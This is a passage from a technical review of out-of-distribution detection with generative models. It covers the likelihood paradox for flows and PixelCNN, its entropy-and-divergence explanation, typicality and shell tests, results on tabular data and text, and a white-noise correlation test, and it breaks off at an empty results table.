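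The networks can tell the image sets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the density of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two clearly. But it gave CelebA, which was not part of the training, about the same density as CIFAR-10. Ordinary training maximizes only the density of the training images, which leaves the density of other images undetermined. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, there is another density that matches the first on all the training images and is arbitrarily high on the OOD images. They construct it by moving probability from the space between the training images to tiny balls around the OOD images. The network's design and the training procedure therefore influence which of these densities training finds.

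Flows detected unfamiliar images much better when fitted to features that carry information about content than when fitted to pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted RealNVP to 1,792 features per image, computed with EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.060 on pixels to 0.733 on the features, and it was above 0.999 for the other five pairings of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels.

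Co-adaptation between coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation either, because PixelCNN and VAEs have no coupling layers and show the same reversal. Local prediction is a more general candidate, since PixelCNN also gives a high density to any image whose pixels are easy to predict from earlier ones.

### Divergence and entropy

How predictable a set of images is can be expressed as its entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use this to explain the reversal without referring to any particular network. Let f be the density of ordinary data, g the density of OOD data and m the density of the fitted model. The expected surprisal of OOD data under the model is

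E_g[−log m(X)] = ∫ g log(1/m) dx = ∫ g log(1/g) dx + ∫ g log(g/m) dx = H(g) + KL(g‖m).

The second step uses 1/m = (1/g) · (g/m). The first term, H(g), is the entropy of the OOD data and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model matches g and positive otherwise. The same formula holds for ordinary data with f in place of g, and subtracting one from the other gives

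E_g[−log m] − E_f[−log m] = [KL(g‖m) − KL(f‖m)] + [H(g) − H(f)].

A density test needs this difference to be positive. A good model makes KL(f‖m) small, so the first bracket is normally positive. But if ordinary data have much higher entropy than OOD data, the second bracket can be negative enough to outweigh it. This can happen even when m equals f.

Two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.5 show both directions, assuming the model matches the ordinary data perfectly. All values are in nats.

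| Standard deviation of ordinary / OOD data | Entropy of OOD data | Divergence | Surprisal of OOD data | Surprisal of ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 / 1 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 2.23 | 0.73 |

In the first row, the OOD data have a positive divergence, but their entropy is 0.69 nats lower than the ordinary data's, so their average surprisal is lower. In the second row, the divergence and the difference in entropy both raise the surprisal of the OOD data, so the test ranks the two sets correctly. The same asymmetry occurs with CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

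The split concerns averages, and a higher average log density for OOD data does not guarantee that a given OOD input has a higher density than a given ordinary one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that it does. Let μ be the average log density of OOD data minus that of ordinary data, and let v be the sum of the variances of the two log densities. If μ is positive, a random OOD input has a higher density than a random ordinary one with probability at least 1 − v/μ².

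A modest difference in each coordinate can make an error almost certain for the whole input. For one coordinate in the first row, μ is 0.375 and v is 0.53, so the bound is negative and gives no information. The actual AUROC is 0.30. With 3,072 independent coordinates of the same kind, μ is 1,152 and v is 1,632, so the probability is at least 0.9988 and the AUROC is at most 0.0012.

The surprisals that Nalisnick and colleagues report give a rough version of this split for real images. A Glow trained on SVHN gave held-out SVHN images an average of 2.057 bits per dimension, and the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave them 2.389, which is 0.332 more. The CIFAR-10 Glow gave CIFAR-10 images 3.464 bits, which is 1.407 more than the SVHN Glow gave SVHN images. If the two Glows fit their own data equally well, 1.407 bits is the difference in entropy and 0.332 bits is the difference in divergence. Subtracting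 the second from the first gives the observed gap of 1.075 bits. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, the same calculation gives a difference of 1.696 bits in entropy and 0.571 bits in divergence. By this estimate, the models do penalize unfamiliar images, but the difference in entropy is about three to four times as large as the penalty.

Nobody knows the true entropy of these image sets. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, citing the difficulty of estimating entropy in high dimensions. They also concede that poor model fit may contribute. If house numbers never occur in the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model would give them zero density and an infinite divergence, which no difference in entropy could offset. The divergence is finite and rather small for real models, which suggests that estimation error is part of the cause.

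### Raising the entropy with noise

If SVHN images get a high density because of their low entropy, adding noise to them should lower it. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested this with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Normally distributed noise was added to the SVHN images only, with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The AUROC was very low with the weakest noise, rose steadily as the noise increased, and was close to 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01.

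This result is hard to explain if pixel variance is the main cause. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the variance of each pixel. Nalisnick and colleagues report average pixel variances of about 0.051 for SVHN and 0.062 for CIFAR-10, so the noisy SVHN images still have clearly lower variance than CIFAR-10 images. The result fits much better with local correlations as the main cause, because independent noise in every pixel limits how accurately a network can predict one pixel from its neighbours.

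The experiment's numbers also fit the entropy account. A standard deviation of 0.01 is 2.56 brightness steps out of 256, and normal noise of that size has an entropy of 3.40 bits per dimension. An image with independent noise added has at least as much entropy as the noise. Expected surprisal is never below entropy, so every model must give the noisy SVHN images at least 3.40 bits per dimension on average. CIFAR-10 had 3.464 bits under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, so the order should change at about this noise level. At a standard deviation of 0.02, the minimum is 4.40 bits, and the order must change for any model that fits CIFAR-10 about as well as Glow does. The experiment confirms that entropy can determine the ranking, but it does not measure how much of the original reversal is due to entropy.

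A detector does not know which images are OOD, so it cannot add noise only to those. Kim and Yoon instead add more noise to images that are less similar to the training data. They compute features with ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and find the highest cosine similarity λ between the test image and any training image. They then add noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) and compute the density of the noisy image with ResFlow, a flow built from invertible residual networks. They tested five pairs of image sets in both directions, and the table gives the AUROCs.

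| Ordinary data / OOD data | Plain density | Density after adding noise | Density of the noise alone | Similarity λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
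| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The noise improved the plain density on all ten pairs, but this is weak evidence for the entropy account. Similarity alone did at least as well on nine pairs and trailed by 0.0003 on the tenth. In the fourth column, Kim and Yoon discarded the image and scored only noise of the chosen strength (using 0.1 in place of 0.4). The image then affects the score only through λ, so the good results show mainly that ResNet-152's features separate these sets. Kim and Yoon do not claim to improve on similarity, and they say the proper comparison for their mechanism is plain density.

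They also tried to isolate the density's contribution by replacing λ with random values that had an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own. With SVHN as the ordinary data, the combined method scored between 0.78 and 0.82, better than the random values alone. But the density without noise already scores at least 0.995 on those pairs, so adding noise according to a poor similarity measure made detection much worse.

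An experiment by Kim and Yoon suggests that entropy is not the only factor. They used pure noise of varying strength as the OOD data. The AUROC of a model trained on CelebA rose at about the same noise level as for one trained on SVHN, and earlier than for one trained on CIFAR-10, even though they consider the entropy of CelebA comparable to that of CIFAR-10. They attribute the discrepancy to the divergence term, which their theory does not control.

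Kim and Yoon also report an AUROC of 0.880 for the plain density on FashionMNIST against MNIST, one of the two original examples of the reversal. Their Glow scored 0.736 on this pair, while Kirichenko and colleagues' Glow scored 0.133, so the choice of image sets does not by itself determine whether the reversal occurs. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the single grey channel three times, which may explain the difference.

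### Why tabular data rarely show the reversal

Many uses of anomaly detection involve tables of data, such as medical test results or payment records. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on one class from each of two physics datasets, with 15 and 50 features, and treated the other class as OOD. The AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.88, with no reversal whichever class the model was trained on. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extended the comparison to all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection.

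Kim and colleagues fitted a simple flow called NICE to half of the normal rows in each dataset and tested it on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies. They compared its density with 13 other detectors and repeated each run ten times. The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, followed by 0.836 for the runner-up. It scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.465). That dataset seems to be hard in general, since eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5 and the best reached only 0.632. For every method, they chose the single group of settings with the best average AUROC over all the datasets, so the absolute scores may be somewhat optimistic.

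Kim and colleagues also propose a criterion to separate a true reversal from a merely difficult dataset. A reversal counts only if more than a share β of the other detectors beat the flow and the smallest of their winning margins exceeds γ. No dataset met the criterion for any β from 8/13 to 12/13 and any γ from 0.3 to 0.6. But the criterion is lenient towards the flow, because a single detector that wins by a tiny margin is enough to stop a dataset from counting as a reversal. And no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset, so no dataset could have met the criterion at those values of γ. The fact that only one AUROC was below 0.5 is more convincing evidence that the reversal is rare.

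Kim and colleagues offer dimension as one explanation. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If the entropy of ordinary data exceeds that of OOD data by more than the divergence, each added dimension can increase the amount by which the average log-density of OOD data exceeds that of ordinary data, as in the example with normal distributions. They prove a version of this for independent features and another for independent blocks of dependent features.

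To test it, they converted images into a smaller number of approximately independent components and trained RealNVP on those. The table gives the AUROC for different numbers of components.

| Ordinary data / OOD data | 1,024 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
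| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

With fewer components, the AUROC moved towards 0.5 from both sides, as the theory predicts. However, the reversal persisted with 30 components, about as many dimensions as a typical table has. Low dimension therefore weakens the reversal but cannot be the only reason it is rare in tables. The evidence from tables themselves is slight. On a dataset of internet advertisements reduced to 500 components, discarding another 10% raised the AUROC from 0.818 to 0.858, but the flow scored 0.875 on the original 1,555 features. Kim and colleagues call this result consistent with their claim but not conclusive.

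Kim and colleagues' other explanation is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than the pixels of an image. A patient's age and blood pressure have different units and no fixed relationship, whereas neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable. They measure correlation indirectly by dividing the data's estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary locally, by the number of features. A low ratio indicates strong correlation. The ratio was at most 2% for four image sets and between 39% and 81% for four tabular ones.

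Among the 28 tabular datasets where the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below one half. This means little without the same percentage for the other 19 datasets. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 features, which were computed by a neural network, have a ratio of 23/512, or 4.5%. That is much closer to the ratios of images than to those of tables, yet the flow had an AUROC of 0.953 on these features, higher than six other neural-network detectors. Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation may fit this case better, since the features describe content and a flow cannot predict them from neighbouring pixels.

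The comparison covers only typical tables. Kim and colleagues did not test genetic datasets, but they point out that these can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features, which would make them more like images in both respects.

### Text scored by language models

A language model is autoregressive, so it assigns an exact probability to a text, as PixelCNN does to an image. Because longer texts have higher total surprisal, researchers usually average the surprisal over the tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes. The exponential of this average is called perplexity.

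*AP-OOD* (2026) tests perplexity as an outlier score for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. The AUROC was 0.992 for Twitter posts, 0.895 for a Covid collection, 0.859 for clinical text, 0.651 for posts from the forum 4chan and 0.483 for a collection of reports. The average, 0.776, was higher than that of three standard methods based on the model's features, but lower than the 0.867 of the paper's own method. Even the lowest score, for reports, is close to chance, which means that perplexity gave almost no information there. Glow's score of 0.055 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN is far below chance because it consistently ranked the images in the wrong order.

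Perplexity also seems to reflect how well the training data cover a text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it to measure how far a reworded statement is from a model's training data. To validate this choice, the researchers replaced perplexity with counts of short word sequences for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data, and reached the same conclusions.

Like plain images, predictable text can come from an unfamiliar source. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) describes this problem in detectors that treat a high probability under a language model as evidence that a machine wrote the text. Formal human prose is also predictable, so detectors that use the raw probability wrongly flag it. Correcting for the probability under a second model, tuned on human writing, raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 on one set of texts and from 0.805 to 0.907 on another. The weight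 of the correction was chosen to give the best result.

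## Where probability lies in high dimensions, and the typicality test

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher density than photographs of animals and vehicles, but its samples never look like house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues begin their 2019 paper on typicality with this mismatch, and add that a model trained on FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any image they tried, though they never saw the model generate one. This can happen because probability is density multiplied by volume, and in thousands of dimensions the region around the density's peak can have so little volume that almost no samples fall in it.

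### A normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions

The standard normal distribution in d dimensions has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At distance r from the centre, its log density is

log f = −(d/2) log 2π − r²/2,

which is highest at the centre and falls in every direction.

The squared distance r² of a random sample from the centre is the sum of d squared coordinates. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so r² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 3,072, these are 3,072 and 78. The distance is therefore close to √3,072 = 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre. Almost all samples lie in this thin shell, and the ball of radius 50 inside it contains about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the probability.

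The interior is empty because it has so little volume. A thin layer at distance r has a volume proportional to r^(d − 1). Moving from r = 1 to r = 2 multiplies this volume by about 10^924, while the density falls only by a factor of 4.5. Further out, the density falls faster, and the two effects balance near r = 55.4.

Mathematicians call this behaviour concentration of measure. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) gives a bound that holds in any number of dimensions:

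P(√(d(1 − ε)) < r < √(d(1 + ε))) ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−dε²/8).

For d = 3,072, the bound guarantees that at least 95% of samples lie between 52.6 and 58.1, which is somewhat wider than the true range. For d = 30, it guarantees only a range from 0.5 to 7.7, which is too wide to be much of a shell.

The surprisal at the centre is 2,823 nats, and the entropy, which is the average surprisal, is 4,359 nats. The log density at the centre is therefore 1,536 nats above average. The surprisal of a random sample has a standard deviation of √(d/2), or 39 nats, so the centre is 39 standard deviations from the average. In one dimension it is only 0.7 standard deviations away, so the centre of an ordinary bell curve does not look unusual.

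The 95% HDR is a ball of radius 56.6, so the HDR test accepts the centre. A two-sided test with the same false-alarm rate can instead flag the 2.5% of samples with the lowest surprisals and the 2.5% with the highest. It accepts surprisals between 4,283 and 4,437 nats and rejects the centre.

| Distance from the centre | Surprisal (nats) | HDR test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,823 | Accepts | Flags |
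| 55.4 | 4,359 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 60 | 4,623 | Flags | Flags |

Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution over images whose mean is a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it because every sample has random noise in its pixels.

### Why the ball is still the smallest region

The HDR is a ball, and it has much less volume than a shell holding the same probability, even though the shell leaves out the interior. This agrees with the earlier proof. The part of the HDR within 54.0 of the centre makes up less than 10⁻⁶¹ of its volume but holds 2.5% of the probability. To recover that 2.5%, the shell's outer radius must increase from 56.6 to 56.8, which multiplies the volume by about 190,000.

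The difference is small on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 190,000 is 12 nats, or 0.004 nats per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues accordingly note that the typical set, which is the shell in this example, has a size of the same order as the smallest region of high probability, although the two regions are not the same.

The better test depends on the OOD inputs. If they follow a normal distribution with the same centre and standard deviation 0.9, they lie about 50 from the centre, and the HDR test detects none of them while the two-sided test detects practically all. If the standard deviation is 1.03, they lie slightly outside the shell, and the HDR test detects 75% of them compared with 65% for the two-sided test. The two-sided test detects fewer because half of its false alarms come from the inner side, where these OOD inputs never fall.

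### The typical set

The typical set extends the idea of the shell to other distributions. For a density p with entropy H, it contains the sequences x₁, …, x_N that satisfy

|−(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) − H| ≤ ε,

which means that their average surprisal is within ε of the entropy. The asymptotic equipartition property (AEP) states that the average surprisal of N independent draws from p converges to H as N grows. It is the law of large numbers applied to surprisal. Once N is large enough, the typical set has a probability above 1 − ε, however small ε is.

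Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which is about 10^95 times as probable as any one sequence with 900 heads. But there are about 10^140 sequences with 900 heads, so a run of 1,000 flips has around 900 heads and practically never 1,000. The all-heads sequence has a surprisal of 0.105 nats per flip, below the entropy of 0.325, so it is typical only if ε is at least 0.22.

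The AEP does not guarantee that the surprisal of a single draw is close to the entropy, because an average over one draw can be far from its expected value. Nalisnick and colleagues address this by treating the dimensions of one input as the sequence. If the coordinates are independent, the log density of the input is a sum of d separate terms, and the law of large numbers applies to that sum. This is why a single point from the 3,072-dimensional normal distribution has a surprisal so close to the entropy. *SCOPED* (2025) also applies typicality to single high-dimensional points, using diffusion models.

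The argument can fail when the coordinates depend strongly on one another. Suppose a coin flip decides whether all 3,072 coordinates of an input have standard deviation 1 or all have standard deviation 0.5. The surprisal is then close to either 4,360 or 2,230 nats, and the entropy is their average, 3,295. A test that measures distance from the entropy would rate an input with a surprisal of 3,295 as perfectly typical, even though this distribution practically never produces an input with a surprisal near that value.

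Photographs have a similar problem. Their surprisals vary too much to lie in a thin shell, because a plain sky is much easier to predict than foliage. Earlier figures allow a rough estimate of this spread. Under one Glow model, the average surprisals of SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ by about 2,290 nats, yet a density test based on another Glow still ranked 5.5% of pairs correctly. If the surprisals are roughly normal, a typical standard deviation for the two sets is about 1,000 nats, compared with 39 for the independent coordinates above.

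Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that the theory does not cover general collections of images. They know of concentration results only for log-concave distributions, whose log density curves downwards everywhere, and for stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics stay the same along a sequence and can be learned from one long run.

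### The typicality test step by step

Nalisnick and colleagues' test avoids part of this difficulty by averaging over a batch of M inputs. It works with any model whose density we can compute or closely approximate, and we can complete every step except the last before new inputs arrive.

1. Compute the model's surprisal for every training input and take the average, Ĥ, as the estimate of the entropy.
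2. Draw K batches of M inputs each, with replacement, from held-out ordinary data.
3. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average surprisal and Ĥ.
4. Take the 99% quantile of the K differences as the threshold.
5. Flag a new batch if its average surprisal differs from Ĥ by more than the threshold.

Steps 2 to 4 are a bootstrap, a method that resamples the data to estimate how much a statistic varies. K was 50 in the experiments, and larger values made little difference. The 99% quantile of 50 numbers lies between the two largest, so a single threshold is rather noisy. Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different random splits and averaged the results.

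Because the test averages before it takes the absolute difference, high and low surprisals in the same batch can cancel. As M grows, the result depends only on the expected surprisal of the OOD data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula expresses this expected surprisal as the entropy of the OOD data plus their divergence from the model. Even a very large OOD batch will therefore pass if the data's low entropy exactly offsets the divergence.

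Nalisnick and colleagues note that their test can fail in this way if the typical set of the OOD distribution lies inside the model's typical set. This is more likely when the model has higher entropy, because its typical set is then larger.

### Why training data worked better than model samples

Nalisnick and colleagues found that estimating a model's entropy by averaging surprisals over the training data worked at least as well for detection as averaging them over samples from the model, the more obvious method, in all but one setting. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged 69% of NotMNIST batches of size 10 using training data and none using model samples. With a Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 78% of SVHN batches of size 2 using training data and 29% using samples. They attribute the difference mostly to the wider spread of the samples' likelihoods, and expect better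 models to reduce it.

Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes*, give a more basic reason to centre an OOD test on the average surprisal of ordinary data rather than on the model's entropy. The entropy is the right centre for a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether an input came from the model. OOD detection instead checks whether the input came from the same source as the ordinary data. A fitted model is never exactly right, so the average surprisal of that data differs from the model's entropy.

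Suppose the model is the standard normal in 3,072 dimensions, but the coordinates of ordinary data have standard deviation 0.95. Ordinary inputs then have an average surprisal of 4,209 nats, 150 below the model's entropy. Both choices of centre can give a 1% false-alarm rate for single inputs, because both use a threshold set on held-out data.

| Centre of the test | Threshold (nats) | Surprisals accepted |
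|---|---|---|
| Model's entropy, 4,359 | 232 | 4,127 to 4,591 |
| Average for ordinary data, 4,209 | 91 | 4,118 to 4,300 |

If the centre is wrong, the threshold has to be large enough to reach the ordinary data, so the accepted range extends equally far on the other side of the centre. The test then misses OOD inputs with surprisals between 4,300 and 4,591 that a correctly centred test would flag.

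Training data are not an ideal substitute either, because overfitting lowers their surprisals. For the 2018 Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it lowers them by about 166 nats per image. Averaging over held-out images instead would remove this offset.

Shchur and colleagues prefer to drop the centre altogether and use the two-sided p-value

p(x) = 2 · min{P(S ≤ s(x)), P(S ≥ s(x))},

where S is the surprisal of a random ordinary input. This handles skewed distributions, for which equal distances on either side of the mean are not equally unusual. One can estimate both probabilities by ranking x among n calibration inputs, as in the one-sided conformal test. Doubling the smaller probability means that a test at the 5% level needs at least 39 calibration inputs instead of 19.

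*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) used a quantile version of the typicality test because the log densities of its ImageNet models were highly asymmetrical. This version performed about as well as the symmetric test.

### Results on batches

The table gives the percentage of OOD batches that Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test flagged. Its false-alarm rate was between 0% and 5% in every case.

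| Model and ordinary data | OOD data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
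| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The typicality test detects SVHN under a CIFAR-10 model, where the HDR test does worse than chance, but it needs more than two images to do so reliably. This is consistent with the estimated spread of 1,000 nats for single images. Averaging ten images reduces the spread to about 320 nats, which makes a gap of 2,290 nats easy to detect.

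A standard t-test on the average surprisals did almost as well. It flagged 44% of SVHN batches of size 2 under the CIFAR-10 model, and all its results at size 25 were within two percentage points of the typicality test's. The success on these pairs therefore comes mainly from comparing averages and detecting differences in either direction, which both tests do, and owes little to the theory of typical sets or to the bootstrap.

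The test still failed on some pairs of datasets. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at a batch size of 150. Nalisnick and colleagues find this unsurprising because, they say, CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. But the condition they give for failure is the reverse, that the typical set of the OOD data lies inside the model's. A simpler explanation is that both datasets come from the same collection of 80 million tiny images, as Wang and colleagues mention, so their low-level statistics, and hence their surprisals, are very similar.

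A Glow model trained on CelebA failed more completely. Its surprisals for CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value, and the average for the CIFAR images was even closer to the entropy estimate than that for held-out faces. Any threshold low enough to flag the CIFAR images would also flag the faces. The distributions overlapped less for PixelCNN and the VAE.

PixelCNN's surprisals had almost the same distribution on NotMNIST as on in-distribution images, so no test based on surprisal alone could separate the two. Nalisnick and colleagues instead applied the maximum mean discrepancy, a general test for whether two samples have the same distribution, to the gradients of the model's log density with respect to the pixels. This flagged all NotMNIST batches of size 10. On MNIST, it flagged only 27% of batches of that size, much worse than the typicality test. It also has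 to compare each batch with training data, which they considered too demanding for a live system.

### Distance to the shell

A normalizing flow offers a more direct way to use the shell. Since the flow's output z should follow a standard normal distribution, one can measure how far z is from the shell:

score(x) = | ‖z‖ − √d |,

where ‖z‖ is the distance of z from the origin. Choi and colleagues tested this on single images with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs.

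| OOD data | Distance to the shell | Plain density |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| CelebA | 0.229 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels | 0.123 | 0.938 |
| Uniform random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score corrects the reversal for SVHN but creates new ones for CelebA and ImageNet, because the ordinary images are not on the shell. Choi and colleagues found that Glow mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to average distances between 42 and 54 from the origin, while the shell is at 55.4. An unfamiliar image can therefore land closer to the shell than an ordinary one and look more typical. Only samples from the model are sure to have normally distributed z. This is another example of the difference Shchur and colleagues describe between fitting the model and coming from the ordinary data. Shchur and colleagues recommend computing a two-sided p-value from the distances ‖z‖ of real ordinary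 images instead of assuming that these distances average √d.

Nalisnick and colleagues applied the shell test to batches, with similarly uneven results. With the CIFAR-10 Glow, it flagged 35% of SVHN batches of size 25, while the typicality test flagged all of them. With the FashionMNIST Glow, it flagged no MNIST batches at any size, but it flagged 96% of NotMNIST batches of size 2, compared with 8% for the typicality test. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the typicality test benefits from the log determinant, which the shell test ignores. This fits the earlier finding that most of SVHN's advantage in density comes from the determinant.

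Even with a perfect flow, the typicality test can miss OOD inputs, because its score reduces thousands of numbers to one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) stresses that ordinary inputs should land on the shell, but OOD inputs can land there too. For example, a z whose first coordinate is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 coordinates are zero lies on the shell, even though its first coordinate is 55 standard deviations from the mean. If the ordinary data are standard normal, so that z and x are the same, this point also has a surprisal equal to the entropy and passes the test.

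### Single images

A two-sided test on single images removes the worst failures of the density test but is far from reliable. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) measured both tests in *The Signal in the Noise*, using flows trained by flow matching, a current method closely related to diffusion models. The entries are AUROCs.

| Ordinary data / OOD data | Density test | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|
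| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 |

The typicality test does better than the density test on the two pairs where the density test ranks the images in the wrong order, and slightly worse on the other four. Density of states estimation, a later method that adds more statistics, did only a little better on CIFAR-10, with 0.802 for SVHN and 0.432 for CelebA.

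A two-sided test can have an AUROC below 0.5 if the OOD surprisals are more tightly grouped around the centre than the ordinary ones. If both sets have normally distributed surprisals with the same mean, and the OOD standard deviation is s times the ordinary one, the AUROC is (2/π) arctan(s). For s = 0.8 this gives 0.43, close to the result for CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Bomatter and colleagues find that the distributions for these two datasets overlap strongly. The result is not surprising, because faces resemble one another more than the varied contents of CIFAR-10 do.

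The surprisals of ordinary images vary widely, which also produces false alarms. Of all the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, the highest-density and lowest-density images both came from CIFAR-10. The typicality test ranked ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds as the most unusual.

Results on corrupted images are similarly mixed. Mackowiak and colleagues trained a flow on full-size ImageNet photographs and corrupted the test images in 15 ways. With a two-sided test on single images, the AUROC was 0.967 for changed contrast and 0.948 for fog, but 0.381 for snow and 0.447 for changed brightness, which are both worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

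### The white-noise test

Wang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody had yet made typicality work for single inputs from general distributions. They argue that the test needs a transformation that turns ordinary data into independent numbers, and that finding it exactly may take far more data, or much better models, than generating convincing images does. So they look for a weaker property that an imperfect model can still have.

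The property they use is white noise, a sequence of numbers that all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Independence rules out every kind of relationship between the numbers, while white noise rules out only linear ones. To obtain such a sequence from an image, they predict each pixel value from the earlier ones and keep the scaled prediction error:

T_t = (x_t − E[x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}]) / σ_t,

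where σ_t is the standard deviation of the error at position t. If the predictions are the true conditional means for ordinary data, the errors for ordinary images are white noise. An autoregressive network can supply the predictions. It needs to get only the means right, not the whole density, which should make the test less sensitive to errors in the model.

An unfamiliar image should leave some structure in the errors. When Wang and colleagues plotted the errors of a network trained on CIFAR-10, the outline of a face was visible in those for CelebA images. They measure the leftover structure with the Box–Pierce statistic,

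Q = d · Σ ρ_l²,

where ρ_l is the estimated correlation between errors that are l positions apart. They include only multiples of 96 up to 1,200, which makes 12 terms. In a 32 by 32 image with three colour channels, a step of 96 leads to the same colour in the pixel directly below. Other steps would add mostly random variation.

For independent normal errors, Q has a mean of about 12 and a standard deviation of 4.9. A true correlation of 0.2 at one of these steps adds about 3,072 × 0.04 = 123 to Q. Even a weak pattern is easy to detect in a single image because the image contains thousands of pairs of errors.

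The test can also catch inputs that lie exactly on the shell. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats two numbers, the coordinates of a point drawn from a circle of radius √2. The average of the squares is exactly 1, so a test of distance to the shell does not flag the sequence. But a correlation test that compares numbers two positions apart will flag it, because those numbers are identical.

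The table compares AUROCs for single images. The first three columns of results use autoregressive networks related to PixelCNN. The last column uses linear predictions instead, which require only the covariances between pixels. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Ordinary data / OOD data | Density test | Two-sided density test | White noise, network | White noise, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
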